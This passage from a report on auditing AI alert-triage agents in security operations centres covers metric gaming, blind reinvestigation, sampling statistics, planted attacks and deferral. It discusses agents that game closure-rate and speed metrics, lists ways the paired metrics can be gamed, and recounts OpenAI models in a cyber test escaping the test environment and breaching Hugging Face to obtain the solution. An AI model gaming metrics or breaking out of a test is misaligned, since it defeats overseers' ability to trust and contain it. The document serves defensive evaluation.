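Some vendors have begun to criticise the usual metrics. Barros (2026) wrote *5 Things to Measure in an AI-Driven SOC (That Didn't Exist Before)* for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst. He calls speed metrics without quality control "an incentive to game the system" and considers the share of alerts an agent resolves alone meaningless unless its verdicts are checked. He describes an agent as "a liability, not an asset" if it closes 80% of alerts and gets 15% of those wrong.

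One of his proposals is investigation coverage, which compares the alerts the AI investigates with those left entirely to people. This metric would expose an agent that has no access to, say, the system that records sign-ins. But coverage also rises whenever a customer connects another source of alerts to Prophet's product, and it does not measure how deep each investigation goes, so an agent could cover every alert by running a single search for each.

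Barros would also measure "time-to-context", the time it takes to assemble the evidence for a decision. As a target, this is safer than MTTR because it pushes the agent to collect logs quickly without pushing it to rush the verdict. It would suit the earlier suggestion to have one agent gather evidence and another decide. The centre would still need to define complete evidence, or the agent could meet the target by collecting less.

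To check accuracy, he wants teams to reinvestigate a sample of the alerts that the agent closed. This is his most valuable proposal, but the resulting percentage is a negative predictive value, which looks high whenever attacks are rare. At the 0.01% base rate, missed attacks could hardly account for the 15% error rate in his example.

Binary Defense, which sells managed detection services, proposes measuring dwell time, the number of days from an attacker's first foothold until someone notices. It advises buyers to ask vendors for their customers' median dwell time before and after deployment, and not to accept closure rates instead. It admits that its own NightBeacon figure measures only speed.

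For comparison, Binary Defense cites the security company Mandiant, whose investigators found a median dwell time of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Much of the rise came from spying operations and cases of North Korean workers hired under false identities, which together had a median of 122 days. The median was 9 days when organisations found the intruder themselves and 25 when an outsider told them.

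Dwell time has an advantage over closure rate, because wrongly closing an alert lengthens dwell time if the attack is later discovered. But an intrusion that nobody discovers has no recorded dwell time, and the NCSC's time to detect has the same gap. Most customers also have too few intrusions for a useful median. They use many tools at once, and Binary Defense concedes that crediting a change to one product is hard. Its proposal also suits its business, because it rewards finding attacks that raised no alert, which a company selling only triage cannot offer.

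### Whether contracts pay for closures

A vendor that earned a fee for each closed alert would have a reason to close more of them. Elastic charges for its security product by computing power and storage, according to its *Open, agentic security operations platform*. Under that pricing, a longer investigation may cost the customer more, so the customer has a reason to want shorter ones. Neither Torq nor Dropzone AI mentions a fee per closed alert when reporting its results.

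Even without such a fee, a vendor can profit from a high closure rate if the customer's board renews the contract because of it. Torq writes that clear measurements separate the AI projects that win more investment from those that lose priority in the next budget, and it advises security chiefs to report closure rates to the board as improved coverage.

### What practitioners report

People who use these tools are less satisfied than the customer stories suggest. Of the 536 security and IT professionals surveyed for *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 63% had seen significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% the year before. About two-thirds said an AI tool had misdirected their team at least once in the past 12 months, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times.

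The increase may reflect wider use of the tools rather than worse performance. The share of organisations actively using AI for security rose from 50% to 78% over the same year, so more people had the chance to see it fail. The respondents also did many kinds of work, and only 10% were SOC analysts.

Survey respondents complained mainly about false positives, difficulty with new kinds of threat, and confident wrong answers. The survey may understate missed attacks, because false alarms are easier to notice than attacks whose alerts were wrongly closed.

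Bromiley's figures on measurement bear most directly on metric gaming:

| What organisations track to judge their AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Time and cost savings | 45% |
| Reduction in false-positive alerts | 41% |
| Time from detection to response | 38% |
| Precision | 37% |
| Recall | 25% |

Only a quarter track the one measure in this list that falls when an agent closes more alerts about real attacks. An agent that closes alerts too readily would improve the first three measures. Bromiley warns that a team that tracks only efficiency may not notice missed threats until an incident reveals them.

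Some 52% of organisations review their AI periodically, 49% examine what went wrong after incidents, and 41% run it in parallel with older systems. A review after an incident can find a wrongly closed alert, but only once the attack has been discovered. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley said people should verify an AI's output "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". By that standard, closures deserve more checking than escalations, which analysts review anyway.

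Bromiley works for Prophet Security, the company that published Barros's proposals, and SANS lists Google, Microsoft and Arctic Wolf among the survey's sponsors. Prophet benefits if buyers worry about verification, while most sponsors would presumably prefer fewer reported shortcomings, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

A separate SANS survey suggests that many centres could not audit their AI's decisions. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, a summary of the results, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. If an analyst pastes an alert into a chatbot and then closes the alert, the case file may contain no record of the chatbot's advice.

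### What audited closures could show

*AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an audit of other security records, in which live scans found that protective software had already marked 51% of infected computers as mitigated. An agent that took that status as proof would have closed the alerts for about half of the infected machines. The figure covers only infected computers, so it is not the share of all "mitigated" labels that were wrong.

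Elastic already records most of what a similar audit of its agents would need. Each case includes the agent's verdict, its confidence and the analyst's closing reason, and automated closures have reason codes. If analysts reinvestigated a sample of cases without seeing any of these, Elastic could compare the agent's and the original analyst's verdicts with an independent one. In the invented example above, this comparison would show that the agent was still right only 62.5% of the time.

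The team could also compare cases closed with the "AI Correct" button to cases where an analyst chose the reason by hand. Analysts probably use the button on easier cases, so the comparison would have to match cases by detection rule and confidence. If the cases closed with the button still contained more mistakes, that would be good evidence that analysts were accepting verdicts too readily.

Vendors can measure missed attacks better than most of their customers can, because they can combine results across customers. Three attack alerts a month, as in the ECS example, are far too few for a reliable false-negative rate, but a vendor with 100 such customers would see about 300. If audits found all of them and the agent had closed 10%, the vendor could report the false-negative rate to within about three or four percentage points after one month.

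## How to find the attacks an agent has closed

### Blind reinvestigation

An audit starts with a random sample of the alerts the agent closed. Software copies them back into the ordinary queue as if they were new, without the agent's verdict, notes or confidence, and an analyst investigates each one from scratch. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict missed 46% of malicious emails, compared with 17% without it, so an auditor who can see the verdict will probably undercount the attacks the agent missed. The queue should also contain alerts that nobody has triaged yet, because an auditor who sees only closed alerts can guess that the agent judged them all harmless.

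Auditors make mistakes too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a centre whose analysts judge 90% of attacks correctly. When the analysts can review all the alerts instead of about an eighth of them, the share of attacks detected falls from 97.1% to 88.5%, because they dismiss some attacks that the system had flagged.

In an audit, such an analyst would overlook one missed attack in ten, which hardly changes the result. False alarms distort it more. The unaided analysts in Bono's study called 35% of harmless emails malicious, and at that rate an analyst auditing 300 closed alerts that were all harmless would report 105 missed attacks. A second, more experienced analyst therefore has to confirm each suspected miss before anyone counts it.

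### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditors reinvestigate 300 closures and find no attack. If a share r of all closures were attacks, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that attacks make up no more than about 1% of closures. As a rule of thumb, if n reviews find no attack, the 95% upper bound on that share is 3/n.

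If an agent closes 10,000 alerts a day, an upper bound of 1% on the share that were attacks still allows for 100 missed attacks a day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviews that find no attack, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. A team that managed 300 reviews a day would need 100 days, and the vendor might well have changed the model by then.

A small audit is even weaker when attacks are rare. If 0.01% of alerts are attacks, a 300-alert sample has a 97% chance of containing none, in which case an agent that closes every alert will pass the audit.

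Recall is harder to estimate than the share of closures that were attacks. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the number of randomly drawn alerts, N, depends on the base rate:

N ≈ G(1 − G) / (w²ε)

Here G is recall, w is the standard error the team will accept and ε is the base rate. For a recall of 90%, a standard error of five percentage points and a base rate of 0.01%, the team would have to review 360,000 alerts.

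### Sampling more where misses are likely

The team can get more from the same 300 reviews by concentrating them on risky closures. In this invented example, the agent closed 10,000 alerts, and software marked 500 of them as higher-risk:

| | Higher-risk closures | Other closures |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed | 500 | 9,500 |
| Alerts reinvestigated | 200 | 100 |
| Closures that each review represents | 2.5 | 95 |
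| Missed attacks found | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated missed attacks | 10 | 0 |

Each reviewed closure is weighted by the number of closures it represents, so the four attacks found give an estimate of ten missed attacks. Without this weighting, four attacks in 300 reviews would give an estimate of 133. If the 300 closures had been chosen uniformly at random, there would have been a 74% chance of finding none of the ten.

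The zero in the right-hand column is very uncertain. A hundred reviews that found no attacks cannot rule out an attack rate of 3%, which would mean about 280 attacks among the other closures. Finding a single attack in those hundred reviews would add 95 to the estimate. Every closure therefore needs some chance of being selected for review, however safe it seems.

Software can mark a closure as higher-risk if none of the agent's searches returned anything, if a log source failed or if the account belongs to an administrator. The agent's stated confidence is a poor measure of risk on its own, because an overconfident agent's worst mistakes would end up in the lower-risk group, which is sampled lightly.

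Marchant and Rubinstein go further by updating the sampling after each batch of reviews, using the results so far to choose where the next reviews will be most informative. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests. These sampling methods only help if the auditors can recognise the attacks in their samples.

### A live audit at Sophos

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes an audit of this kind at Sophos, a company that monitors its customers' networks. AACT uses conventional machine learning rather than a language model. It predicts whether analysts would investigate a new alert, based on how they recently handled similar ones. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them.

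The system sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. It draws equally from each category of alert, so rare categories make up a much larger share than they would in a plain random sample. From this sample, Turcotte and colleagues estimated a false-negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

A false negative here is any closed alert that deserved an investigation, whether or not it was a real attack. In a six-month dataset from the same company, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If that share held for the 3.1 million alerts, a 1.36% miss rate would mean about 5,700 were wrongly closed. Most did little harm, since in all but two cases the same event raised other alerts that the system handled correctly. Both exceptions stemmed from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

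Turcotte and colleagues do not give a margin of error for the 1.36%, the sample size, or the weights they used. The estimate must be reweighted because the sample draws equally from categories of very different sizes. Sophos's analysts normally see AACT's threat score beside each alert, so the reviews are not blind if the sampled alerts show it too.

The diverted alerts also help with training. Sophos does not train the model on alerts that AACT closed, so that the model does not learn from its own decisions. The diverted alerts supply human decisions on the kinds of alert that analysts would otherwise stop seeing.

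### Scoring the investigation as well as the verdict

Auditors can learn much more from 300 closures if they also ask whether the evidence justified closing each alert at the time. Premature closures may be common even where attacks are very rare. If auditors judge 60 of the 300 premature, the rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 25%, which is precise enough to compare two agents or two versions of the same agent. Auditors should decide whether each alert was an attack before they open the agent's record to see what it searched.

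Expel, which runs security operations for other companies, has inspected its analysts' work in a similar way. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the company used ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods. On a typical day, analysts handled about 500 alerts. An inspector drew 20 at random, went through a check sheet for each, and failed the day's work if there were more than four defects. Expel fixed the defects and tracked the trend in them. For example, after inspections showed that analysts investigated Amazon cloud alerts in different ways, it automated those investigations.

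A daily pass is weak evidence. If 10% of the alerts had a defect, the day would still pass about 96% of the time, and a sample of 20 from 500 alerts has only a 4% chance of including any particular one. The trend over a month is more useful because it covers about 600 inspected alerts.

In *How to Measure SOC Efficiency and Performance (Lessons from the Frontlines)*, Expel's Ben Brigida (2025) has since recommended using AI tools to score all of a human team's work against a written standard instead of sampling it. But when an AI agent does the work, the model that scores it may share the agent's blind spots, as happened when AIDA's reviewing roles accepted an inadequate search. AI scores could still be a good way to choose which closures people reinvestigate.

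### Planted attacks

A team can plant attacks to test the agent on cases with known answers, without the long wait for real attacks. If the agent misses 4 of 100 planted attacks, its measured false-negative rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 10%.

That interval assumes 100 separate attacks. A hundred alerts from one scan are closer to a single test, and ALERT-BENCH had the same problem. The interval also applies only to attacks like the ones planted.

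Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, built a tool for planting attacks in a working SOC. They took the idea from gravitational-wave observatories, which add artificial signals to their data to check that they would notice a real one. The tool works in four steps:

1. It stores recordings of network traffic from separate stages of attacks, such as scanning a network or exploiting a mail server.
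2. It joins several recordings into one attack and rewrites the addresses to match the organisation's network.
3. It replays the attack into the traffic that the SOC's sensors monitor, and the sensors raise alerts in the normal way.
4. It compares the analysts' reports with the known details of the attack.

Rosso and colleagues tested the method on 124 students, who worked mostly in pairs as tier-1 analysts for 50 minutes. Every group faced the same two attacks, but about half worked with 14% of the detection rules turned off. Those rules flagged activity such as the use of chat software, which this university did not need to police. Of the groups with the rules off, 71% reported at least one attack, compared with 57% of the other groups.

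Almost all of the gain came from the attack that raised only one high-priority alert. With the rules off, 55% of groups found it, compared with 28% when they were on. For the attack that raised several alerts, the figures were 39% and 31%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A test made up of attacks that raise several alerts could therefore miss a serious weakness in an agent.

The percentages are weak evidence about professional analysts because the participants were students who knew that at least one attack was coming and earned course credit for finding one. But the experiment shows that planted attacks can reveal a modest change in how a SOC works, and a team needs to detect such changes when it compares two versions of an agent.

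Replayed traffic is a better test for people looking at network alerts than for an agent with wide access. An agent that checks the supposed victim's computer will find no trace of the attack, because nobody attacked it. A thorough agent might therefore close the alert with good reason and score worse than a careless agent that escalates it.

Purple-team exercises avoid this problem because the testers actually carry out the attack steps. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks these exercises often give a SOC better value than covert red teaming, since the testers can use the time they save to cover more routes of attack. To test an agent, the testers need to hide the exercise only from the agent and anyone reviewing its verdicts.

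Test attacks are difficult to disguise as real ones because testers tend to reuse the same tools, accounts and addresses. A vendor that knows these can tune its product to escalate the alerts they trigger. Case history can instead lead an agent to close alerts it should escalate. If analysts close last month's exercise with the note "authorised test", an agent that reads past cases may assume the next alert from the same tool is also a test and close it, even when a criminal is using the tool. The team should keep exercises out of the history the agent reads and vary them each time.

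The answers also need protection. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, described a July incident in which OpenAI's models were taking a test of cyber skills with their usual safeguards off. To get the solution, the models exploited an unknown software flaw, left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A triage agent could find the answers much more easily if the exercise plan were in a ticket it could search.

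### Evidence that arrives later

Some wrong closures come to light without a test. The quickest sign is often a reversed verdict, when a customer complaint or a new alert sends an analyst back to an old case. Brigida recommends tracking these reversals. They may come hours or months after the closure, and a team that never rechecks old cases will record none, even if it has closed real attacks.

Confirmed incidents give better evidence, but it comes later. Once investigators know which accounts and machines an intruder used, they can list every alert involving them since the intrusion began and mark the ones the agent closed. To estimate the agent's miss rate, they should leave out incidents discovered only through an alert the agent escalated, because the agent necessarily caught those.

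Suppose analysts and outsiders independently discover ten intrusions that had raised alerts, and the agent had closed all the alerts for three of them. The estimated miss rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The count excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered, and the agent may have missed a larger share of those.

Threat hunting can uncover these attacks sooner. Chismon favours hunts in which analysts form a theory about a plausible attack and search the logs for it, although he expects many hunts to find nothing. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats*, reports similar advice from the security company Secure.com, which also advises teams to review low-severity alerts that software closed.

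Evidence from dwell time, the period between first intrusion and detection, arrives even later. Mandiant's median of 14 days, cited earlier, would be a tolerable delay for checking an agent, but its median for spying and North Korean worker cases is 122 days, which would be too long. If the centre keeps logs for only 90 days, investigators may not be able to tell what the agent could have seen.

Near misses turn up sooner than attacks the agent missed entirely. Brigida's team treats an incident that raised only one alert as a near miss, because wrongly closing that alert would have hidden the incident. An incident with five alerts should also count as a near miss if the agent closed four of them.

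### From trial running to closing alone

All these checks are easier before the agent has any authority. In a trial run like the one Torq recommends, analysts should decide every alert without seeing the agent's verdicts. Another person then settles the cases where the agent and the analyst disagree, and also checks a sample of those where they agree, because both may have closed the same attack.

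A short trial contains too few real attacks to measure an agent's miss rate precisely, so it has to include planted ones. At 10,000 alerts a day and a base rate of 0.01%, two weeks would include about 14 real attacks, and an agent that caught them all could still have a miss rate as high as 19%.

The team can then let the agent close one type of alert at a time, though it cannot require separate proof for every type. Sophos's dataset had 4,002 categories, and 2,246 of them made up 99.8% of the alerts. Requiring 300 clean reviews for each of those 2,246 would take about 674,000 reviews. It is more practical to group alerts by the logs an investigator needs and the harm a miss would do. The team might let the agent close alerts about unusual logins to ordinary employees' accounts early on, and do the same for administrators' accounts much later or never.

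Sophos sets its threshold for closing alerts according to the false-negative rate it will accept, and that threshold determines the closure rate. In tests on past alerts, accepting a false-negative rate of 1.5% let the model close 34% of the queue. If Sophos started from a target closure rate instead, that target would determine how many attacks the model missed.

The team should also write down in advance what will cost the agent its authority over a group of alerts. Reasonable conditions include:

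- The agent closes a real attack that the available logs would have revealed.
- It misses more planted attacks than the agreed limit.
- The vendor changes the model, its instructions or its tools, in which case the agent returns to a trial run.
- A log source that the agent depends on fails or changes.

Official guidance supports most of this in general terms. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) tells organisations to test AI tools in their own environment, using noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, before adopting them. They should then watch for declining accuracy and review a tool's role if it becomes unreliable. The guidance also suggests asking vendors for figures from live operations, including false negatives, and asking how they prevent automation bias. The agency's July notice adds that organisations should give agents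 more autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, and that they need a way to halt an agent.

Separate guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and international partners recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. It puts "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

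Closing an alert can pass these rules too easily because it looks low-risk and reversible. But analysts seldom reopen a closed alert, and the logs eventually expire, so closures need an audit to be reversible in practice. In the Directorate's example of a SOC, the organisation gains confidence over time in a platform's ability to "suppress false positives", but the example doesn't mention any check on the suppressed alerts.

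Banstola and colleagues describe a modest example of a staged rollout. Two researchers first used the university's agent for their own triage, and experienced analysts joined only for the last four months. The agent's tools could read data but not change anything. The researchers widened its use once they felt comfortable relying on its output. That test is reasonable for an assistant but too weak for an agent that closes alerts alone. In their survey of the field, Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

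### Agents that hand over uncertain alerts

An agent that passes doubtful alerts to analysts should leave fewer wrong closures for auditors to find. In this approach, called learning to defer, one model classifies the alert and a second decides whether to accept that answer or ask an analyst. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to cases where the analyst is also unsure.

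A comparison in the Sophos paper shows why deferral is promising. Turcotte and colleagues ran an older system, DeepCase, on a public set of simulated attacks. In an average test of 127,152 alerts, it left 8,558 unscored, and 6,389 of those were attacks. Its recall was 93% on the alerts it scored, but 67% if the unscored attacks count as misses. A centre that closed the unscored alerts would have discarded the system's most useful sign of an attack. If it sent them to analysts instead, its main concern would have been the 7% of attacks that DeepCase missed among the alerts it scored.

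*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a deferral model that keeps learning. Each time it defers an alert, an analyst confirms or corrects the priority, and the model uses the answer to adjust what it defers next. On one public dataset, it deferred 37% fewer alerts than the comparison methods. On another, it cut wrong priorities for high-severity alerts by 98%. These tests used recorded network data, so they do not show how well the method works when analysts are tired or logs are incomplete.

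The feedback is again one-sided, because analysts correct only the alerts that the model defers. The system also stores the alerts that analysts have validated and applies the stored priority to any later match without asking again. If an analyst wrongly marked an attack as normal, matching alerts would skip review until someone corrected or removed the entry. A random audit has to include alerts that the system never deferred and alerts that matched a stored entry.

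Deferral rules can also fail because their numbers are mismatched. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates any alert with high uncertainty, even if its probability of being an attack is below the escalation threshold. They define high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, but the escalation threshold is about 9%. The safety rule therefore never changes a decision, because every alert it covers is already above the threshold. A team can find this kind of fault by counting how often each safeguard has changed the agent's decision.

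### A scorecard that pairs speed with misses

The scorecard below applies Forrester's advice on pairing metrics to triage. Each speed or workload measure has a partner that should expose missed attacks or investigations that stopped too soon:

| Speed or workload measure | Paired measure | How someone could still game the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to resolve | False-negative rate on planted attacks | Investigate alerts that resemble tests carefully and rush the rest |
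| Closure rate | Missed attacks estimated from a blind, reweighted audit | Give auditors too little time to recognise an attack |
| Alerts handled per hour | Share of audited closures that were premature | Run irrelevant searches to satisfy the check sheet |
| Time to detect staged attacks | Share of staged attacks never detected | Stage noisy attacks that any agent would notice |
| Share of alerts deferred to analysts | Known incidents in which the agent closed an alert | Hunt less, or delete logs before anyone can trace an incident back |

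Most of these tricks require control over both the agent and the test. The people who are accountable for the closure rate should therefore not choose the audit sample, write the planted attacks or decide how long to keep the logs. Each paired figure should also appear with its sample size, because "no missed attacks" could come from 30 reviews or 30,000.
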